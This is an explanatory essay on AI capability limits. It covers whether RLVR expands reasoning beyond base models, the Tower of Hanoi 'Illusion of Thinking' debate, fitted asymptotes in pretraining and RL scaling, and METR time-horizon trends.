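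Training can also enable a model to solve a problem it has failed on every previous attempt. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model, failed all 1,024 attempts at a programming problem about switching on lamps, so its success rate was very probably below 0.3%. After RLVR on mathematics and coding problems, the model solved it in 74 of 1,024 attempts, or 7%. It is less clear whether the training drew out a skill the model already had or taught it a new one, and researchers have been debating that question since 2025.

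### Does RLVR go beyond the model it starts from?

The argument is mostly about a measure called pass@k. Researchers sample k answers to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one answer is right. If the model solves problem i with probability $p_i$ per attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{the average over all problems of } 1-(1-p_i)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is large, pass@k measures how many problems the model can solve at least once in k attempts, which researchers call its coverage.

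Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. If a model solves each of a test's two problems on 10% of attempts, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@256 is practically 100%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared RLVR-trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using the same prompt and up to 16,384 tokens per answer for both. The models were open, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, and had up to 32 billion parameters. With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds,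 the starting models overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In a training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess some answers correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results showed the same crossover, and guessed code is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

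They concluded that a trained model's reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, didn't have this limit in their tests and raised the whole pass@k curve.

Part of the evidence for that conclusion is weak because it covers only two problems. For those, Yue and colleagues measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained models' reasoning, to show that the reasoning was already present in the base model. The pass@k curves are much stronger evidence, though they show what these training runs did, not what every possible run would do.

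### Why an unsolved problem teaches nothing

There is also a mechanism that could produce a ceiling. Most of these runs use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. For each problem it samples a group of G answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards it or away from it:

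$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one answer in eight is right, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the right one.

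If all eight are wrong, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, spell out the consequence. Write $g_i$ for the change in the model's parameters that would make answer i more likely. The reward-driven part of the update adds up these changes, each multiplied by its answer's advantage, and every advantage is now zero:

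$$0\cdot g_1+0\cdot g_2+\dots+0\cdot g_G=0$$

The model learns nothing from the problem on that visit, so it learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one success only 1.6% of the time. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, with 512 problems per step from a pool of about 48,000, so each problem came up about twice. For a one-in-1,000 problem, the chance of even one rewarded answer in the whole run was around 3%.

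Training on some problems can also make a model lose rare solutions to others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces lost coverage to problems that the starting model solves only occasionally. In a test with 3,000 problems, ordinary GRPO lost some of these rare solutions, while a variant that kept the model close to its original behaviour on risky problems preserved them. At least part of the lost coverage therefore comes from a fault in a particular training recipe, which developers can fix.

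The derivation covers only what the model learns from one problem on one visit. Training on other problems changes the same parameters and may make the hard problem easier. A developer can also change the recipe so that some attempts succeed, for instance by sampling more answers or adding hints. When Yue and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem instead of eight, coverage improved slightly, but the starting model still had higher coverage at large k.

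### Experiments that seem to pass the ceiling

The training runs may have been too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged RL expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's comparison includes ProRL v2, a later model from that line of work. But on physics problems at the 8,000-token limit used in its training, ProRL v2's entire gain came from finishing more answers before reaching the limit.

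Yang also looked for problems that a trained model solved but its starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, each of which it had finished. Eight failures are weak evidence of inability, since they are consistent with a success rate as high as about 31%, so this test should fairly easily make RL appear to have added new abilities. Even so, after subtracting the reverse cases, such problems added at most 2.1 points to any of the 20 models' scores on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang resampled the answers or read them. These results don't refute Liu and colleagues, who used different tests, but they are a reason not to assume that longer training has settled the question.

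In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to solve a problem without ever getting a reward on it. They invented four algebraic systems, one of which disguises arithmetic as a cipher. They used RLVR to train Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on expressions that chain two to five operations. Of the chained problems that a starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became reliably solvable, which they define as a success rate of at least 12.5%. The average success rate on those problems was about 60%.

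Gains on each step compound, by the same multiplication of probabilities that LeCun used against language models. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the model completes all five 17% of the time. It can learn without a successful five-step answer because the rewards come from single steps. The zero-advantage derivation is still correct about training on the five-step problem directly, but the model learns to solve that problem anyway.

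Wang and colleagues count this as a new capability, but the starting model could already have had it in a weak form. By the rule of three, 128 failures show only that its success rate was below about 2.3%, and a model with the 0.24% rate in the example would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts 27% of the time. Still, a rise from under 2.3% to 60% is very large, and in most uses a model that succeeds less than one time in 40 can't do the task.

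Cai and colleagues report the largest average gain in coverage, but they tested a different method. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit. They then gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, followed by ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models and three mathematics benchmarks was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. With plain RLVR, it was 0.5 points lower.

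The teacher's solutions provide a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand coverage. The experiment therefore shows that RLVR with some outside help can pass a limit at which plain RLVR often stops, but not that plain RLVR can pass it. The main comparison also has no version with the teacher but without the curriculum, so it can't show how much each contributed.

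Cai and colleagues' average change of −0.5 points for plain RLVR combines a gain of about 14 points for Qwen3-8B with a loss of about 15 for a Llama model. Some of the starting scores look too low. A DeepSeek model already trained for long reasoning got 0% and 3.3% on a single attempt at the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B-Base, which had no RL, got 16% and 12%. If the test set-up was holding some models back, part of the gain from either kind of training may be elicitation.

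Cheng and colleagues give the most direct evidence on plain RLVR. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and then sampled 1,024 answers per problem on six benchmarks, with these results:

| Benchmark | Solved in 1 attempt, before → after | Solved in 1,024 attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
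| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 97.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| BoxNet (puzzles) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

Accuracy at one attempt rose on every benchmark. Coverage fell on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but it rose on the third, AIME 2025, and rose a lot on BoxNet. When coding problems were added to the training, BoxNet coverage reached 67%. A Gemma model trained on the same mathematics increased its BoxNet coverage from 16% to 30%, although its accuracy at one attempt fell.

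The AIME changes are too small to support either side. The fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the starting model had solved one three times and the other once. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 on a problem would fail all of a second 1,024 attempts 37% of the time, even with no training in between. The rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved only once.

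Some programming problems show much clearer changes in both directions. The starting model solved a problem about summing differences in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, it failed all 1,024 because every program it wrote was too slow. On the lamp problem, successes rose from 0 to 74, and luck is not a plausible explanation for either change.

The BoxNet gain is too large and consistent to be noise, but it could be partly elicitation. The same mathematics training raised Qwen's score on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, from 12% to 54%. That training is unlikely to have improved the model's reading so much. More plausibly, the model learned to give answers in the form the test requires, and something similar may have helped on BoxNet.

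Cheng and colleagues also looked for new strategies by classifying the approaches in 16 answers per question from each model. They found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the starting model's 16. But the starting model can use an approach up to 17% of the time without it appearing in 16 samples. In their mathematical model, coverage can rise or fall merely because training changes how often a model uses strategies it already has.

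### The claim that survives

The BoxNet results refute the claim that RLVR always narrows what a model can solve. They also refute the claim that the starting model sets an upper bound, if that bound is what the starting model can solve in the same set-up with the same number of attempts.

The bound is testable only if it is stated for a specific number of attempts by the starting model. A language model gives every possible string of tokens a probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would hit on a correct answer given an astronomical number of attempts. The bound therefore rules nothing out if its defenders say only that the starting model would have found the solution eventually.

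In published runs on open models with up to 32 billion parameters, RLVR has mostly made models more reliable on problems they already solved occasionally, at least in mathematics, physics and programming. It has seldom produced solutions to problems that were out of the starting model's reach. When every attempt at a problem fails, the model can improve on it only through a lucky success when the problem comes up again, training on other problems, or outside help.

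This is a claim about recipes that people have tried. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RLVR would eventually beat the base model at large k. Most of the tested models also come from a few families and had far less RL than a leading company could run. Even if RLVR could only ever make a base model's best work reliable, a company could still raise the limit by pretraining a better base model.

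The narrow claim also doesn't imply that RLVR adds little. A system that gets each step of a 100-step task right 95% of the time finishes the whole task 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Better reliability on single steps can therefore make a system useful to an employer for whole tasks that it used to fail almost every time.

### Puzzles with a thousand moves

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published what looked like a much more general failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of people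 have to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who may be left with whom.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, taking 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

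Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came mainly from the design of the tests. Lawsen's three objections aren't equally strong.

The best objection concerns River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Failures on those puzzles provide no evidence about the models' abilities. But the unsolvable puzzles can't explain why Claude also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and typically made its first illegal move after about four.

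Lawsen's second objection is that long solutions don't fit in the permitted output. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. The objection therefore holds for the largest towers, but a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the collapse, but commenters pointed out that it wrongly assumed models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen's revised explanation is that models cut their answers short, and one output did include "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain some failures, but it can't explain wrong moves, and Claude's first wrong move with 12 disks came before move 50.

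Finally, Lawsen changed the task by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and two other models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is plausible because the program is a standard textbook exercise. It shows that the models could state the method. This is compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that models couldn't carry out the method move by move for hundreds of moves, even when given the algorithm. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) re-examined the two puzzles and reports that models had the most trouble when the prompt demanded the full solution in one pass.

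Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which helps explain the shape of the collapse. Suppose a model makes an uncorrected mistake on one move in 1,000. It solves eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks under 2% of the time. On a chart of success against disks, this looks like a sudden drop, although the error rate per move is the same at every size. A model with a tenth of that error rate would show the same drop a little more than three disks later. Real models don't fail this regularly, since Claude sometimes went wrong earlier on larger towers, but we should expect some collapse from any system that makes occasional mistakes and doesn't correct them.

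The pattern persists in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the design to nine puzzles and to models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, and still describes a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution gets too long for a model to keep track of. Given the arithmetic, the useful question is how far the collapse moves from one generation to the next, and whether it matters when models can use tools. Lawsen's test suggests that tools can matter a great deal, because a computer running a correct program for 15 disks makes all 32,767 moves without error. A model that is weak at long, unchecked execution can still complete long, exact tasks if a program can carry out the steps.

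The Apple results therefore support the specific claim that models trained with the recipes of early 2025 could not reliably write out several hundred dependent moves without tools, even with longer reasoning. They give little support to the broader claim that this limit is fundamental. The weakness on River Crossing may even have an ordinary cause, because Shojaee and colleagues think that large versions of that puzzle are rare on the web and so in the training data.

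### From two model families to a whole method

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested 12 models from two open families, OPT and Pythia, with between 70 million and 30 billion parameters. On multiple-choice mathematics questions from the benchmark MMLU, accuracy stayed at 19–20% at every size, although the loss fell by 31%. On simple arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Twelve models from two families may be too few to treat the flat MMLU accuracy as a ceiling on what scaling can do for mathematical knowledge.

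The 12 models come from two families, and models in the same family share their training data and most of their design, so they are closer to two independent tests of the method than to 12. If we treat each family as one random draw from all possible recipes, two failures are compatible with as many as 78% of recipes succeeding. Even a count of two is too high, because the families resemble each other and researchers built them at about the same time.

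The test itself may also have been part of the problem. Random guessing would score 25%, so a steady 20% suggests that something was biasing the models towards wrong answers. In a separate experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before any intervention. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Those scores match 8 and 7 right answers out of 16, so the sample may have been tiny, but they hardly fit a firm ceiling at 20%.

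Results from another model family show that the ceiling isn't a limit of the method. Qwen3-14B-Base has the same general architecture as the OPT models, also learned by predicting text, and has less than half as many parameters as the largest of them. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, it solved 73% of MATH500 with one attempt per question, and it had to produce each answer instead of picking one of four. MATH500 isn't the same test as MMLU, but a model that knew no mathematics couldn't get that score. Marín had varied only the number of parameters, while the Qwen developers also used different data and a different recipe. Marín concludes that the study documents limits in specific implementations, "not paradigm failures".

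## Reading a ceiling off a fitted curve

Repeated failures are poor evidence of how far a method could go, so forecasters often check whether its successes are levelling off. They fit a curve to the scores so far and extend it. If the curve has an asymptote, a value it approaches as a resource such as compute grows without limit, they may take that value as the method's ceiling. This can work when the scores have already begun to flatten, but the fit gives a ceiling only for the training recipe that produced those scores.

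### Why early data rarely reveal an asymptote

Many processes that end in a plateau begin like exponential growth. The standard example is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped (a sigmoid). Let X be the height of an exponential curve at some moment and K the ceiling. A logistic curve that starts out the same way has the height

$$Y=\frac{X}{1+X/K}$$

While X is tiny compared with K, the denominator is almost exactly 1 and the two curves coincide. When X stands at a tenth of the ceiling, Y is X/1.1, which is only 9% lower. To find the ceiling at that stage, a forecaster has to measure the 9% gap accurately. Rearranging the formula shows how accurately:

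$$\frac{1}{K}=\frac{1}{Y}-\frac{1}{X}$$

With a perfect measurement of Y, this gives the right answer, K = 10X. If the measurement is 5% too low, K comes out at 6.3X, and if it is 5% too high, K comes out at 21X. If it is 10% too high, the gap disappears and the data show no ceiling. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the exponential exactly. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the growth rate from the same data, and a slightly slower exponential can account for part of the gap.

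The ceiling may still be close. X needs 3.3 more doublings to grow from a tenth of K to K, which takes 23 months if X doubles every seven months. At that point the logistic curve is at half its ceiling, which is its inflection point, where growth begins to slow. The two curves differ by 9% today, by a factor of two after 23 months, and by a factor of 11 after another 23. So a good exponential fit to the early data is weak evidence against a ceiling a few doublings away, and a good logistic fit to the same data is weak evidence for one.

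### The floor under pretraining loss

The best-known fitted asymptote in AI belongs to pretraining. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they built. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}(N,D)=E+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

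Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves E, the irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at about 1.69. With their other constants, the formula gives Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) a loss of about 1.94, which is only about 0.25 above the irreducible loss.

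The irreducible loss exists because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure what name a novelist will give the next character. The best possible predictor of a fair coin has a loss of 0.69 per toss, because it can only assign each side a probability of one half. The best possible predictor of text would have a loss of 1.69 if the next token were always one of about 5.4 equally likely options.

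That floor limits how well anyone can predict the text, but ability may keep growing as loss approaches it. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the ability in question. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a hard calculation, and the probability a model gives the right result rises from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Hundreds of improvements of that size would fit into Chinchilla's remaining 0.25.

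Measured abilities track loss only loosely. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which benchmark scores are noisy and only weakly tied to pretraining loss. In Marín's tests of the OPT and Pythia models, the same fall in loss left one mathematics score flat and multiplied an arithmetic score by 13. Developers also train their models with reinforcement learning after pretraining. That stage has a different objective, so the floor on pretraining loss doesn't apply to what it adds.

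### A sigmoid that predicted correctly

For reinforcement learning, researchers can fit the score itself. The most thorough attempt is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested them every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. To the share of right answers, R, they fitted

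$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score before that training, and A is the asymptote. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Once C is well past $C_{\text{mid}}$, each doubling of C divides the remaining gap to A by about $2^B$.

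Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings from their experiments into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the earliest stretch, had an asymptote of 64.5% and a B of 1.7. Performance over the second 50,000 hours followed that curve closely. A curve fitted to the whole run had an asymptote of 65.5%. In three separate runs of a smaller version, the asymptote varied by at most 1.5 points. A larger model also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 hours.

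This is a success for curve fitting, but it was possible because the curve had already begun to flatten, since Khatri and colleagues count everything beyond about 30,000 hours as the run's high-compute part. The estimated ceiling also depended on the type of curve. When they fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the same data up to 50,000 hours, the asymptote was 100%. Leaving out the first 5,000 hours changed it to 74%, while the sigmoid's asymptote stayed at 64.5%. So fitting two reasonable formulas to the first half of the run gave very different ceilings, with the model eventually solving either every problem or about two thirds of them. The second half of the run supported the sigmoid, at least up to twice the computing power used for the fit.

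The search procedure only considered asymptotes between 45% and 80%, so it could not have reported a ceiling of 90%. The best fit lay well inside that range, so the restriction probably did not cause the result. But a reader who sees a fitted ceiling should check which values the search allowed.

### Whose ceiling is it?

One of the experiments that led to ScaleRL shows that a fitted asymptote may have little to do with a method's real limits. In this kind of training, one program generates the model's answers and another updates the model. Both calculate the probability of every token, but rounding makes their results differ slightly. The update uses the ratio of the two probabilities, so small mismatches can distort training. When Khatri and colleagues switched both programs to 32-bit numbers (FP32) in the model's final layer, the fitted asymptote rose from 52% to 61%.

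Fitting the same formula to the earlier curve would have given a ceiling of 52%. The fit might have been excellent, but the obstacle was rounding error. How much the fix helped also depended on the rest of the recipe. Within the complete ScaleRL recipe, removing it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though the fix still helped the larger one. Other changes, including bigger batches of problems and a longer limit on the model's answers, also raised the asymptote. The larger model had a much higher asymptote and surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. Many other settings mainly changed how quickly the model approached its asymptote.

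A method's ceiling is at least as high as the asymptote of its best recipe. If the fit is right, the fitted asymptote for one recipe is therefore a lower bound on the method's ceiling. Forecasters are wrong to quote it as an upper bound unless they have a reason to think that no other recipe does better, and most of the 400,000 GPU-hours went into finding recipes that did better.

The asymptote also depends on the test. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. A forecaster looking only at the benchmarks would have missed that progress.

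### Two laws that fit equally well

A year later, Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a law that has no plateau. In this "log-linear" law, each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points:

$$R(C)=R_0+s\,\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $s$ sets the gain per doubling, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the point where the line leaves the starting score. The law can't hold forever, since a score can't exceed 100%, but it implies no ceiling below 100%.

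Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen3-14B-Base runs, one on mathematics alone and one with 5,000 coding problems added. They report an R² (the share of variation in the scores that the curve explains) above 0.99 "on average" for both laws. That must refer to fits to the average score over the benchmarks, because on single benchmarks R² was between about 0.85 and 0.99 for both laws. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable over the range of the data. They also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both laws are good approximations over a short enough range, so we should expect a close fit to either whether or not a plateau is coming.

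Both runs then continued to step 350, using nearly twice the computing power. Scores in the mathematics run kept rising and followed the law without a plateau more closely than the sigmoid. The run with added coding problems flattened on several benchmarks and in the average score, as the sigmoid predicted. The two runs shared a base model and an algorithm, and no one could have told from the quality of the early fits which law would better predict each run. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the computing power for mathematics and average scores, but less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks.

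The fitted ceilings were sensitive to how computing power was measured. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the second run had reached 36.7% at step 200. From the same scores, Cheng and colleagues got a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured computing power in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they measured it in training steps. The model therefore had either about 12 points left to gain or about one, depending on the unit.

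Scores also rose above the fitted ceilings when the training data changed. The sigmoid for the run on mathematics alone had an asymptote of 36.1% on AIME 2024. With the coding problems added, the model scored 46.2% after the same number of steps. A copy of the base model trained by distillation from a larger model scored 63.0%. A forecaster could have been right that the first run was approaching 36% and still have greatly underestimated what developers could get from that base model.

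### The trend in time horizons

Claims about AI as a whole usually rest on a different chart, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff give each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve for the chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

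A second fit then gives the trend. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon, h, against the model's release date, d, and draws a straight line:

$$\log h=\beta_0+\beta_1 d$$

If the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line over time, the horizon grows exponentially. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes.

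In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, two of them at its Wharton School, challenged this trend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, already in the past. They also fitted a model with separate sigmoids for two technologies, base models and reasoning. The three fits differ in more than their shape:

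| | Exponential | Single sigmoid | Two-technology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the trend | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| What the fit tries to match | Logarithm of the horizon | The horizon itself | Successes and failures on tasks |
| Mean squared error in the horizon | 340 | 27 | 204 |
| Inflection point | None | 6 June 2025 | 21 November 2024 (base), 6 June 2026 (reasoning) |

The single sigmoid does far better on the error measure, but METR's line wasn't fitted to minimise that error. The error is measured in raw minutes, so the few models with the longest horizons dominate the result. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 225, while estimating a five-second horizon at ten times its real value gives a squared error of about 0.6. On METR's logarithmic scale, the second mistake is far worse. Each curve therefore does well on the measure it was fitted to, and the comparison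 can't show which is right. The sigmoid's extra parameter also makes it easier to match 15 points, and nobody had held back any points to test the curves on.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge all of this. They call the comparison unfair and continued exponential growth plausible, and they write that it is "impossible to rule out either alternative from data alone". They say they aim to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile.

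METR rejects a logistic fit because its staff had seen no sign of the growth slowing down, and because fitting only the left side of such a curve lets small differences in the data "yield wildly different asymptotes". The second problem also appears in the calculation with X and K. It is a good reason not to believe any particular ceiling, including the one implied by the Wharton sigmoid. But the same data can't rule out a ceiling, so the problem doesn't justify extending the exponential a long way.

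### What later models did

The single sigmoid has turned out to be wrong. A logistic curve inflects at half its ceiling, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of about twice the horizon at that time. The leading models then had horizons of around two hours (about 110 minutes for o3, released in April, and 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August), so the implied ceiling is roughly four hours.

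METR had already published a higher estimate before the Wharton paper appeared. In December 2025, it added Claude Opus 4.5, which isn't among the paper's 15 models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for that model and about 12 for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even its lower end is above the implied ceiling. The change METR made to its task suite in the meantime can't explain the jump, because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 earlier models with the new tasks and most of the results fell within the old confidence intervals.

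In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists cases where forecasters declared a trend finished too soon, and the Wharton paper comes first. His criticism of the single sigmoid is fair, but forecasters who trusted the exponential also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By early March, that forecast already seemed much too conservative to her.

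The measurements have also become more uncertain. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. The interval is this wide because METR has too few suitable tasks. The best models now solve most of the suite, and METR has had to estimate how long humans would take on many of the longest tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. With errors this large, a slowdown of 9%, or even 50%, could go unnoticed.

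METR updated its measurements again on 20 November, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models do worse on work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its employees considered none of the results useful. That result covers only current models, and we would need scores from several generations to tell whether judgement is improving quickly, slowly or not at all.

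The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubles at a constant pace throughout, the ability behind it must be growing faster above 30 minutes than below.

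The apparent shape of progress depends partly on the scale. A logistic curve plotted in hours has an inflection point halfway up, but on a logarithmic scale the same curve has none and flattens throughout. Anyone who says that AI has passed an inflection point should therefore name the scale and explain why a step on it matters.

### Growth from successive technologies

The Wharton paper's more important argument doesn't depend on the June 2025 date. Ge and colleagues suggest that the smooth trend is the joint product of technologies that each grow quickly and then saturate. In their two-technology model, the horizon is

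$$h=\gamma_1\,b\,(1+\gamma_2\,r)$$

where b is the quality of the base model and r the quality of its reasoning training, each following its own sigmoid over time. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ scale the two contributions, and r counts as zero for models without reasoning. Because the two multiply, progress in reasoning can keep the total rising after base models have levelled off.

They also prove that the product of a fixed number of sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points eventually flattens. At first all the factors grow exponentially, and so does the product. As each factor saturates, it stops contributing and the growth rate falls, until the product flattens after the last inflection point. Exponential growth continues only if new technologies keep arriving. On this view, someone who extends METR's line is implicitly predicting further breakthroughs.

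The data offer some support for this. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculates from METR's early 2026 update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power and they can no longer increase that share so quickly. Ge and colleagues have in mind this kind of burst, which depends on one new technique. Their theorem doesn't cover it, because the percentage growth rate of a product of plain sigmoids can only fall. Growth in the fitted model can speed up because reasoning enters the model partway through.

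Alexander largely accepts this picture of how technologies develop. In the airspeed example, the ramjet was the last of three or four such technologies. The disagreement is over whether the next technology will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the field, since a curve fitted to past horizons contains no information about inventions that don't exist yet.

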